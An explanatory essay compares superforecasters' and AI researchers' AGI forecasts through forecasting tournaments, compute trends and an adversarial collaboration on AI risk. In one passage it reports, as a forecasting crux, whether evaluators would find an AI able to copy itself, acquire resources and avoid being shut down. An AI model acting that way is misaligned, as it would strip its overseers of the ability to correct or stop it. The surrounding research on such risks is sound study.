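# Do superforecasters know too little about machine learning to forecast AI?

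## Superforecasters, AI researchers and the charge between them

Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments, mostly on questions about politics, conflict and the economy. In recent years researchers have also asked them about artificial intelligence, especially artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most or all intellectual work at human level. Superforecasters have often expected AGI to arrive later than AI researchers and people at the companies that build the most advanced systems do.

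There are two possible explanations for the disagreement between superforecasters and AI researchers. One is that superforecasters know too little about machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, and so fail to see how fast the field moves. The other is that people close to a technology overrate it, and that a generalist's distance is an advantage. Both could be true, since superforecasters could underestimate the pace of progress while AI researchers overestimate it.

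### How the Good Judgment Project chose its superforecasters

The word "superforecaster" comes from a competition that the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research wing of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five university-based teams recruited volunteers and sent IARPA daily probabilities on questions like those intelligence analysts face. Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016) report in *Superforecasting* that more than 25,000 forecasters made well over a million predictions. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers had launched in 2011. After two years it was so far ahead that IARPA stopped funding the other four teams.

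Each year the project grouped the top 2% of its forecasters into elite teams. In the second year there were five teams of twelve, as Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) report in *Forecasting Tournaments*. The project chose these forecasters solely by their rank at the end of a season, regardless of degrees or job titles. A season lasted about nine months and included over 100 questions, according to Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*.

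The forecasters' skill was real and fairly stable. Among thousands of people guessing, someone will come top by chance and sink back the next year, and some of the experts whom the project informally consulted predicted that this would happen to the top forecasters. But Tetlock and colleagues found no slide toward the average from one year to the next. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives a correlation of 0.65 between one year's performance and the next across all the project's forecasters, not just the elite. Tetlock and colleagues left later experiments to determine how much of the elite teams' lead came from the flattering label and not from talent.

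The kinds of events the forecasters were good at predicting matter more here. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, describe the 344 questions that had come due by the end of the third year. Typical ones were whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011, and who would win Taiwan's presidential election in January 2012. Questions stayed open for 1 to 549 days, 114 on average, and IARPA generally wanted an answer within a year. It also avoided events with less than a 10% or more than a 90% chance of happening, because it considered them too easy.

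Forecasts about AGI differ on all these points. They look years or decades ahead, many of the probabilities are very small, and the technology does not exist yet. The tournament record alone therefore cannot show that the skill carries over to AGI, though these differences do not prove that it fails to.

The same tournament offers a first, mixed hint about the value of subject knowledge. Moore and colleagues asked forecasters to rate their own expertise on each question, and the ratings had little to do with how accurate or well calibrated the answers were. But Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023) note in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* that volunteers who scored higher on tests of political knowledge did forecast better.

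### Scores, calibration and the two views

IARPA ranked the teams by the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between a stated probability and what happened. In the version that Atanasov and Himmelstein set out for a yes-or-no question, the score is

2 × (p − y)²

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to the price of oil passing some threshold by June. If it does, the score is 2 × 0.2² = 0.08. If it does not, the score is 2 × 0.8² = 1.28. A forecaster who says 80% many times over, and is right on 80% of those occasions, will average 0.32. One who says 50% every time gets 0.5. Bluffing costs something too: had the first forecaster said 100% each time and still been right on 80% of occasions, the average would have been 0.4.

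A good score depends partly on calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. The Good Judgment Project's volunteers were very well calibrated overall. On average, they were 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time. They did worse when they were completely certain, as those forecasts came true only 84% of the time. But calibration is not enough. In a city where it rains on half of all days, a weather forecaster could say 50% every morning and be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. A good forecaster also has to give high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't, which researchers call discrimination or resolution.

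Overconfidence here means stating probabilities that are too extreme or ranges that are too narrow, while optimism means expecting things too soon. Someone who is 90% sure that AGI will arrive within a particular two-year window may be overconfident even if the window is in the right place. Someone who spreads the same probability over forty years may still be too optimistic if the range starts too early. Critics have accused AI researchers of both, and each charge needs its own evidence.

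The project also trained its forecasters in a session of about an hour. Among other things, they learned to take what psychologists call the outside view, which means asking how often something like the event has happened in similar circumstances. The inside view starts from the workings of the particular case. To forecast whether North Korea will test a nuclear weapon this year, a forecaster taking the outside view would first count past tests per year, while one taking the inside view would first look at satellite pictures of the test site and the state of negotiations. Good forecasters use both, generally starting with the outside view.

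The outside view is hard to apply to AGI because nobody has seen one arrive, and the answer depends heavily on which cases count as similar. A forecaster who looks at earlier predictions of human-level AI sees that they repeatedly failed and predicts a late date. Another who looks at how steadily computing trends have continued may predict an early one, and that is also an outside view. Mellers and colleagues point out that suitable precedents are hard to find even in geopolitics, where the Cuban Missile Crisis is only a loose guide to Russian nuclear threats in 2023.

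### Compute, algorithmic progress and capability curves

The charge against superforecasters depends on three ideas from machine learning, and none of them is hard to state.

A modern AI system is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (its parameters) that turns an input, such as the beginning of a sentence, into an output, such as the next word. Training means running examples through the network, measuring the error on each, and slightly adjusting the parameters to reduce the error. **Compute** is the total amount of arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For language models, a rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per word-piece of text. A network with 100 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion word-pieces, would need about 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers can increase compute by spending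 more money, buying better chips or training for longer.

**Algorithmic progress** is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. It comes from better network designs, better training methods and better ways to choose data. Its gains multiply with growth in compute. Suppose, for illustration, that developers use four times as much compute every year while better algorithms halve the amount required. In effect, the resources behind the best system grow eightfold a year. After five years, a forecaster who had counted only the compute would expect growth by a factor of about 1,000, when the combined factor is nearly 33,000. Specialists often measure this growth in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten, so that they can add the rates instead of multiplying. In this example, compute contributes roughly 0.6 OOM a year and algorithms 0.3, for a total of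 0.9.

Researchers have found that a network's prediction error falls smoothly as compute rises, a regularity known as a scaling law. Typically, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error that training can still remove by about the same percentage. In debates about AI, scaling means relying on this regularity by building larger systems and training them longer on more data. A **capability curve** plots something closer to what users care about, such as the share of problems solved on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions), against compute or time.

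Benchmark scores can rise sharply even when the underlying error rate falls gradually. If a mathematics problem needs twenty correct steps in a row, a system that gets each step right 90% of the time will solve about 12% of such problems (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). At 98% per step, it will solve about 67%. Someone who had watched only the scores might have thought the early ones hopeless and been surprised by the later ones. A score that rose quickly last year may also level off this year only because few questions remain to solve.

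People in this dispute tend to conflate two kinds of knowledge. One is knowing that the trends exist and how steep they are, which a diligent outsider can learn from a few charts. The other is judging whether the trends will continue, which involves questions such as whether training data will run out or whether lower error on text leads to competence at a job. Those judgments require deeper knowledge of the field, and even specialists disagree about them.

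### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best-known comparison of the two groups is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The tournament covered threats to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other sources, along with dozens of shorter-term questions, some about progress in AI. Karger, an economist, runs the institute with Tetlock and Josh Rosenberg.

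The tournament had 169 participants. Williams, in a post on its biological questions written with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reverses the two numbers, apparently by mistake, since 89 superforecasters completed the opening survey. Participants counted as superforecasters if they had either the original Good Judgment label or a top result in later short-run tournaments held by Good Judgment Inc., the project's commercial successor. The institute recruited experts by advertising and by approaching academic departments, research laboratories and organisations working on existential risk.

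In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Karger describes the four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. In the third stage the organisers merged the teams, and in the fourth each team saw what the others had concluded and could revise its forecasts once more. Participants gave reasons for their forecasts at every stage, writing more than five million words in total.

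Paying people for accurate forecasts about 2100 is difficult, so on long-run questions the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting what other participants will say. They also gave prizes for good written explanations. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The organisers needed a way to judge whether AGI had arrived without a long argument over definitions, so they asked whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the risks of advanced AI widely known, would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. Hadshar reports the following median answers.

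| Group | Number answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| AI domain experts | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |

The two groups disagree far more about when AGI will arrive than about whether it will. The AI experts' probability of AGI by 2030 is nine times the superforecasters'. Their probability of AGI by 2050 is a little over twice as high, and both groups think AGI is likely by 2100.

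With only five experts, the median is the middle person's answer, so the 9% and the 46% are each close to being one individual's opinion. During the tournament, the spread of forecasts on this question roughly tripled among the AI experts, while it shrank by about 42% among superforecasters.

When the question was worded differently, AI experts still expected advanced AI sooner than superforecasters did, but the size of the gap changed. The organisers asked for the date of a first "advanced AI", which had to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test and three other hurdles. Superforecasters gave a median of 2060, and nine AI experts gave 2046. After the tournament, the institute surveyed a larger group about the chance of AGI by 2070, defined as AI cheap and capable enough to substitute fully for human labour, or a change in the world just as profound. The median was 13% among 78 superforecasters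 and 20% among 23 AI experts, a gap of seven percentage points, compared with more than 25 on the Bostrom question for 2050. The later survey had no incentives or discussion and set a higher bar, so it does not cancel the earlier result. But the Bostrom figures give the most dramatic picture of how far apart the groups stood.

Not all AI researchers outside the tournament expected AGI soon either. Hadshar lists three surveys from 2017 to 2019 with median dates between 2060 and 2068 for human-level machine intelligence, a stricter standard that requires machines to outperform people at every task. The surveys predate most of the recent progress, but they still suggest that knowing machine learning does not necessarily lead people to expect AGI soon.

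The groups also differed in ways unrelated to technical knowledge. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about AI is common, according to a passage of the tournament report that a reader quoted in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Another commenter gave dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, and suspected that experts willing to join such an unusual project were open to unusual conclusions. So a gap between the groups' medians cannot by itself show how knowing more about machine learning affects a forecast.

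### The two charges, premise by premise

The complaint that superforecasters do not understand the technology came partly from inside the tournament. Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, wrote afterwards that many of the others suspected recent AI progress of being the same sort of hype that had disappointed people before, and that they could not be brought to look closely enough to see why McCluskey disagreed. Set out in steps, the charge runs:

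1. Superforecasters know less about machine learning than AI domain experts and insiders (people who work at companies developing frontier AI) do.
2. For that reason they give too little weight to scaling, algorithmic progress and capability curves.
3. As a result, their forecasts about AI are too slow.
4. Their AGI dates therefore deserve a discount.

The reply turns the same reasoning on the specialists. Some XPT teams made a version of it in their written reasons, citing the poor record of past predictions about advanced AI, with the futurist Ray Kurzweil among the examples. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the tournament's peer-reviewed write-up, give it some support. They found that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts over long horizons but not over short ones, and also overestimated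 how worried others were. Their suggestion is that people look for confirming evidence more freely once the danger of an embarrassing result recedes. The finding is about risk and not about dates, and the suggestion could apply to sceptics too. In steps:

1. AI domain experts and insiders are closer to the technology than superforecasters are, through their choice of career, their daily attention and, for insiders, their financial interest.
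2. For that reason they give too much weight to recent progress and to the inside view, and too little to how similar predictions turned out.
3. As a result, their forecasts about AI are too fast, too confident, or both.
4. Their AGI dates therefore deserve a discount.

In the podcast interview, Karger said superforecasters might have given lower odds of human extinction because they didn't know enough about the subject, or because the experts were biased. Hadshar, also undecided, says that superforecasters may be less prone to groupthink than domain experts, but that there is little evidence that their accuracy extends to technical subjects, distant dates or unprecedented events.

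Career histories, tests of knowledge and the forecasters' own explanations can settle whether superforecasters or AI researchers know more about machine learning, and which group is closer to the field. Few would dispute either fact. But these facts alone prove little about who forecasts better, since the Good Judgment Project picked its best forecasters without regard to credentials and they kept winning.

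It is harder to establish how much weight people gave to each consideration. Their written reasons help, as do their forecasts of contributing factors, such as how much a developer would spend on training a system. But somebody may have considered an argument that is missing from a write-up. Williams cautions that participants contributed unevenly to the team summaries and that these do not capture every argument. "For that reason" is also a causal claim, and testing it means comparing superforecasters who know more machine learning with those who know less, or teaching some of them and seeing whether their forecasts change.

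Scored forecasts are the natural way to test whether a group underestimates or overestimates AI progress. In the early XPT results, superforecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks more than the experts did, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. These errors alone do not show that superforecasters knew too little about machine learning, because a forecaster who has never heard of scaling laws may give the same number as one who knows them well but expects them to break.

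A single question is very weak evidence of which forecaster is better. If Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030, a forecast of 1% will get a Brier score of 1.96 and a forecast of 9% will get 1.66, both terrible. If Bostrom does not, the scores will be 0.0002 and 0.016, both excellent. The 9% forecast does better on average only if the true chance was above 5%, and we can't tell from one outcome whether it was 3% or 8%, so it takes many questions to tell such forecasters apart.

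Discounting anyone's AGI date because of their errors on next year's benchmarks requires evidence that such errors carry over to events decades away. Comparisons from other fields can help with that, as can checking whether the people who do best on short-term questions agree on the long-term ones. How much to discount one group's date also depends on how wrong the other group is. If superforecasters turned out to be five years late and insiders ten years early, superforecasters would have been too slow, as charged, but their date would still be the better one to use.

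## What technical knowledge the forecasters had, and whether more of it changed their minds

The first premise of the charge, that superforecasters know less about machine learning than AI researchers do, is hard to deny as a general claim. But "knowing about machine learning" can mean at least four things. They do not always go together, and some help a forecaster more than others.

### Four kinds of familiarity

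Some people know how to build AI systems, which includes designing a network, training it and finding out why the training went wrong. Some know the measured trends, such as how fast developers have increased training compute. Some know the arguments about AGI, such as whether larger language models will lead to it or researchers still lack some basic idea. And some have information that AI companies have not published, such as the results of last month's training run.

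A person can easily have one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. An engineer who trains networks to steer robot arms may not know how much compute went into the largest language models. An analyst can compile those figures from public documents without ever having trained a network. Bostrom, the philosopher, knows the arguments but does not build AI systems. Someone in a lab's finance department may know how many chips the company has ordered for next year, but not what the engineers will do with them.

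The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk about that work competently with the people who do it. Interactional expertise comes from spending a long time with those people. Collins spent years among physicists who were looking for gravitational waves. He could not have built a detector, but he once answered technical questions so well that physicists could not reliably tell his answers from a specialist's.

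People who build models have contributory expertise in machine learning. A forecaster may need only interactional expertise, enough to follow a dispute about whether training data will run out and to notice when a confident specialist is bluffing. Studying machine learning does not give an outsider access to unpublished information.

### What the tournament's participants knew

Very few AI specialists answered the XPT's questions about AGI, five for one question and nine for another. According to the tournament report, the experts as a whole included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories, graduate students with backgrounds in synthetic biology, and generalist researchers at think tanks.

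Peter McCluskey, the superforecaster who complained that others dismissed AI progress as hype, was also unimpressed by the experts. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), the Forecasting Research Institute's report on a follow-up project, quotes McCluskey as not having noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Well-published AI researchers did take part, so this is hard to explain unless McCluskey never met them. That is quite possible, since participants worked in teams and there were so few AI experts.

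Other participants gave similar accounts in online discussions. One, recruited as a biology expert, admitted going along with everyone else's predictions on the AI questions. Another complained that most of the people who were worried about AI had only a surface understanding of machine learning. These anecdotes come from a handful of people who chose to write about the experience, and people who fail to win an argument often conclude that the other side didn't know enough.

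Superforecasters' own admissions are somewhat better evidence. In the follow-up project, Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the future price of computing power. One sceptical forecaster said the question was completely outside their expertise and invited corrections. Another said they were relying mostly on crude estimates of current trends. So the first premise is probably true of many superforecasters, at least when it comes to knowing how to build systems.

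However, the XPT figures for 2050 suggest that something besides technical knowledge divided the groups. The median for all experts was almost the same as for the AI experts alone, and more than twice the superforecasters'. At least some experts from other fields must therefore have answered more like the AI experts than like the superforecasters. It is unlikely that they reached their answers through experience training neural networks. They may have been existential-risk researchers who knew the arguments well, or they may have copied others, as the biologist did.

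### Four months of persuasion

Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap between superforecasters and AI experts. If the superforecasters were sceptical because they lacked information, talking to people who had it should have narrowed the gap more. The original tournament report, *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023), describes "minimal convergence of beliefs". In the later journal article, Karger and colleagues note that neither side materially moved the other, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

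This was a weak test, though. The tournament had 59 questions, and McCluskey recalled that the organisers asked participants to work on at least 15 of them. Damien Laird, another participant, noticed that comments and messages dwindled over the months. McCluskey had also spent so much time on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, that he had mostly forgotten that smart people thought recent advances were hype, and he had no explanation ready for them.

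McCluskey had one success, with someone who thought it a great mystery how an AI could ever understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical treatment of causation, and the person began to think the problem might be solvable. If the forecasters' problem is missing information, supplying it should change their minds in this way. But if few of the experts knew much about machine learning either, they had little knowledge of it to pass on.

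### The adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and a single subject. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree learn to state each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds.

Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 22 people. Eleven were sceptics: nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT and had written good explanations. The other eleven, the "concerned" participants, were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the project, recommended many of them, and several had strong forecasting records.

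The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year, for at least a million years.

The project lasted eight weeks. Before the discussions, the sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, arguing that this could be the most important century in history. They could also attend three one-hour sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and ARIA, a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's position. The rest of the debate took place on an online forum. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

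Afterwards, the sceptics' median forecast had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' had fallen from 25% to 20%. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and another raised theirs only to correct a typing error. The sceptics' mean forecast fell slightly. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to the attention AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

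The sceptics seemed to understand the case they rejected. In a closing survey, participants listed the best arguments for each side, and the arguments for concern that the sceptics listed largely matched those from the concerned participants. Several sceptics mentioned that AI had progressed faster than people expected, and one added that exponential growth is hard to model.

One concerned participant, however, estimated that greater efficiency adds an order of magnitude of progress every two years, and that increased spending adds another. None of the summaries of this argument that Rosenberg and colleagues quote from sceptics includes a rate. Someone can accept that a trend is steep without knowing how steep, and a closing survey about the best arguments would not reveal this. The researchers acknowledge that understanding the other side may go deeper than being able to summarise it.

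### What kept the two sides apart

Rosenberg and colleagues first looked for disagreements that events before the end of 2030 could settle. They and the participants suggested about 250 possible "cruxes", near-term questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the long-term risk. The best crux for bringing the sides together was whether an organisation such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

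The calculation for a typical pair of participants shows how little even this would help. The sceptic put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and the concerned participant at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If METR found these abilities, the gap would widen to about 30.3 points, because the concerned participant would become much more worried. If it did not, the gap would shrink to 19.2. Combining the pair's forecasts gives about a 22% chance that METR finds them, so the expected gap is

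0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

or only about one point less than before. Part of the reason is that the sceptics started so low. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of later putting it above 1%.

The sceptics gave higher odds than the concerned participants on some questions about AI's abilities. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that AI would solve one kind of new mathematical problem by 2030, while the median concerned participant gave 10%. On a question about coding, the figures were 70% and 65%. The sceptics gave much lower odds on robotics (5% against 20%) and on AI writing new AI (2% against 10%). These were ten-minute forecasts by very small groups, but they suggest that the sceptics had noticed AI was improving.

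The longer-term forecasts reveal more about the disagreement. In the table, "powerful AI" means AI that outperforms humans at the thinking involved in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 (final forecast) | 0.12% | 20% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| World economy grows more than 15% in some year before 2070 | 2% | 43% |
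| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The two sides agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive this century but disagreed greatly about what would happen next. The sceptics thought that even a very capable AI would leave a "long tail" of important tasks to humans, as self-driving cars had done. They expected physical work to be harder to automate than mental work, and businesses to adopt AI slowly. Some also thought that developers would run out of useful training data, or that there was a limit to what AI could learn from text.

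More knowledge of machine learning could correct a mistake about training data or the limits of text. It would help less in judging how fast factories install robots or how governments respond to a dangerous technology, questions on which an AI researcher has no obvious advantage over a good generalist.

Lack of trust was a further obstacle, because the sceptics knew what the specialists thought but did not see it as a reason to agree. Rosenberg and colleagues asked how participants would react if at least three of five named researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, halved their estimates of the risk. The concerned participants would have become far less worried. The median sceptic would not have changed their estimate at all, and one explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently anyway. The sceptics would have learned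 most from a change of mind among superforecasters.

In its summary of the project, the Forecasting Research Institute attributes part of the dispute to more general views about the world. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants gave such arguments more weight, and began from the idea that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. One reader replied that anyone who predicts a break with precedent has to give a longer argument, whatever their general outlook. Another agreed but thought this didn't help the concerned side, because long arguments about the future usually turn out to be wrong.

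### How much the lack of movement proves

In the podcast interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger rejected poor engagement as the explanation for the disagreement. He saw no evidence that people would have agreed after 1,000 hours instead of 50 to 100, but nobody has tested this.

The choice of participants also made changes of mind less likely. The sceptics had already taken part in the XPT and still put the risk below 1%, so any superforecaster whom the earlier arguments had persuaded would not have qualified. The result is better evidence about the firmest doubters than about superforecasters in general.

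Adversarial collaborations rarely end with one side giving in, whatever the subject. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 completed projects and found that the projects usually led to a deeper understanding of the problem, not a clear winner. A failure to converge is therefore poor evidence that either side was too ignorant or too stubborn to learn.

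Arguments about AI do change some people's minds quickly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of an audience before and after a talk by Soares, who leads an institute that campaigns on AI risk, and a discussion that included counterarguments. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. The audience had chosen to attend and heard mainly from one side, so the newcomers may have moved towards the speaker's view. But the pattern suggests that the arguments change minds most when people first hear them, and the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had heard them long before. Before the talk, people who knew the arguments well gave estimates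 that were, on the whole, no higher or lower than those of people who did not.

A critic of superforecasters can still object that learning the arguments is a poor substitute for working knowledge. The sceptics had eighty hours, or two working weeks, and spent much of that time writing forecasts. They could learn the arguments about AGI and some of the trends from Karnofsky's essays and the question sessions, but not what people learn from training models or from spending years among those who do. The project did not test whether that kind of knowledge changes a forecast.

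The objection is fair, but it does not establish whether more technical knowledge would make forecasters more concerned about AI or less. The concerned side included generalist researchers, and two of the sceptics were domain experts. Working knowledge of the field also did not lead most of the AI researchers surveyed from 2017 to 2019 to expect human-level machines soon.

The charge is about forecasting when powerful AI will arrive, but Rosenberg and colleagues tracked forecasts of whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. A large change in the first forecast could barely affect the second. The chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is roughly the chance that powerful AI exists by then, multiplied by the chance that it causes a catastrophe if it does. If the sceptics' medians belonged to one person, that person would put the chance of powerful AI at 90% and the overall risk at 0.12%, which implies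 a chance of about 0.13% that powerful AI would cause a catastrophe. Suppose this forecaster learned a great deal about machine learning and moved the expected arrival of powerful AI from 2080 to 2040. Their estimate of the risk by 2100 still could not rise above about 0.13% unless they also came to see powerful AI as more dangerous.

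## What forecasters assumed about spending, chips and algorithms

Three of the XPT's questions bear directly on whether superforecasters gave too little weight to growth in compute and better algorithms. Participants forecast how much developers would spend on compute for the largest AI experiment, how much a fixed amount of computing power would cost, and how much less compute a standard image-recognition task would need. They could answer these questions without having an opinion about AGI or its dangers.

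Hadshar converted the answers into yearly rates and compared them with the assumptions in two models that specialists had built to forecast advanced AI. One came from Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that collects data on AI's growth, and the other from Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. The last column of the table below adds recent measurements. The figures for spending and chip prices come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. The figure for algorithms comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international panel of researchers.

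| | Superforecasters | All XPT experts | Specialists' models | Recent measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending on the largest training run | 6.4–11% | 5.7–19.5% | 34–91% (Epoch AI) | about 250% |
| Algorithmic progress, OOM a year | 0.09–0.2 | 0.15–0.23 | 0.35–0.75, later 0.21–0.65 (Epoch AI) | about 0.3–0.8 |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 4.1 years | – | 2.5 years (Cotra) | 1.7 years |

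Each question was answered by 31 or 32 superforecasters but only five to seven AI specialists, so the expert column covers experts of every kind. About two-thirds of those experts were AI specialists or people who study existential risk in general.

Hadshar's post gives two different ranges for Epoch AI's assumption about algorithms, and Epoch AI used both. Its log of changes shows that it took the higher range from a poll of its staff and replaced it in July 2023 with the lower one, which it based on measurements in computer vision. Hadshar writes that neither XPT group's range overlapped with Epoch AI's. That is true of the range from the staff poll, but the experts' range overlaps slightly with the later one. The superforecasters' range just misses the later range and is well below the one from the staff poll.

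The XPT ranges probably also understate the forecasters' uncertainty. Participants gave low, middle and high estimates for each year, and Hadshar calculated the growth from one year's low estimate to another's, then did the same for the high estimates. Participants weren't asked for a range of growth rates, and might have given a wider one if they had been.

### Spending on the largest training run

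The superforecasters' median for the largest experiment by the end of 2024 was $35 million. At 11% a year, the top of their range, this would grow by 2030 to

$35 million × 1.11⁶ ≈ $65 million

Epoch AI later studied 45 frontier models and found that the cost of training them had grown 2.4-fold a year, or by 140%. At that rate the figure for 2030 would be

$35 million × 2.4⁶ ≈ $6.7 billion

or about a hundred times as much.

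The comparison is a little unfair to the superforecasters, because the 11% is an average over the 26 years to 2050. When they forecast 2030 directly, their median was about $100 million. But their median answers also imply that spending would grow from $35 million in 2024 to about $300 million in 2050, doubling only every 8.4 years. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in 2025. Ukrainska Pravda's *Training the Grok 4 AI cost $490 million* reports Epoch AI's estimate of the cost. Epoch AI warns that its figures for Grok 4 rely on vague public statements by xAI. But even if the true cost was only two-thirds of the estimate, xAI passed the superforecasters' implied figure for 2050 about 25 years early.

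The forecast for 2024 was already too low when they made it. Hadshar points out that OpenAI had probably spent about $50 million on training GPT-4 by August 2022, two months before the tournament closed. But OpenAI had not yet released the model or disclosed its cost. Some insiders would have known the figure, but outsiders could not have looked it up, however much machine learning they knew. By 2024 the gap was much wider. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion that year on computing for research and development, including about $500 million on the final training runs of models it released, such as GPT-4.5. In 2020 Cotra had assumed a billion-dollar run by 2025, which was too high, but she missed by a much smaller factor.

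Hadshar quotes the XPT teams' written reasons at length. Some of the arguments may have come from experts, since the later teams were mixed.

Several teams thought that training costs had already stopped growing. One wrote that they had been "stuck in the $10M figure" for years, citing AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system from 2017, and PaLM, a language model that Google announced in 2022. In an influential 2018 analysis by OpenAI, the cost of the largest training runs doubled every 3.6 months, or grew about tenfold a year. Another XPT team calculated that to stay on this trend, the largest run of 2021 should have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion, whereas GPT-3 had cost $4.6 million. It added that if the trend had continued, a run would soon have cost $200 billion, more than the total budget of even the biggest companies.

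The forecasters were right that tenfold growth could not last, but they wrongly assumed almost no growth after it, either out of deliberate caution or because people generally find compounding hard to imagine. The actual rate fell between their 11% a year and tenfold. The team that thought costs had levelled off was factually wrong, though the error was hard to spot from public information. It had compared a few very different systems, which is a poor way to find a trend.

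The teams also made some reasonable assumptions that turned out to be wrong. One team wrote that the days of "easy money" might be over, since Meta and Google were cutting costs. In 2022, Cotra similarly judged a billion-dollar training run by 2025 less likely because technology shares had fallen. But after the release of ChatGPT, AI companies raised and spent far more. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, though this spending covers much more than a single training run.

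The argument that data would run short came from people who had followed the research. DeepMind had shown in 2022, with a model called Chinchilla, that developers were building networks too large for the amount of text they trained them on. One XPT team concluded that models with more than about 100 billion parameters would not have enough data, that developers would therefore use less compute in the near term, and that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion word-pieces, so by the usual rule of thumb it took

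6 × 7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.4 × 10¹² ≈ 6 × 10²³ FLOP

In 2023 Epoch AI put the largest run to date at around 10²⁵ FLOP, about 17 times the team's figure. The team had heard of scaling laws but was still wrong about compute. Another team cited a LessWrong essay about the same discovery and suggested that text-based systems might be "hitting a wall", though the essay's author doubted that this would last, since developers could turn to video and other data.

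Other arguments were weaker. Some teams expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to reduce what developers spent, but developers had been using the savings to train bigger systems. Spending would fall if they instead kept the savings and trained systems of the same ability. One team suggested that the recent surge in spending was just researchers "showing off" and that companies would soon spend more sensibly.

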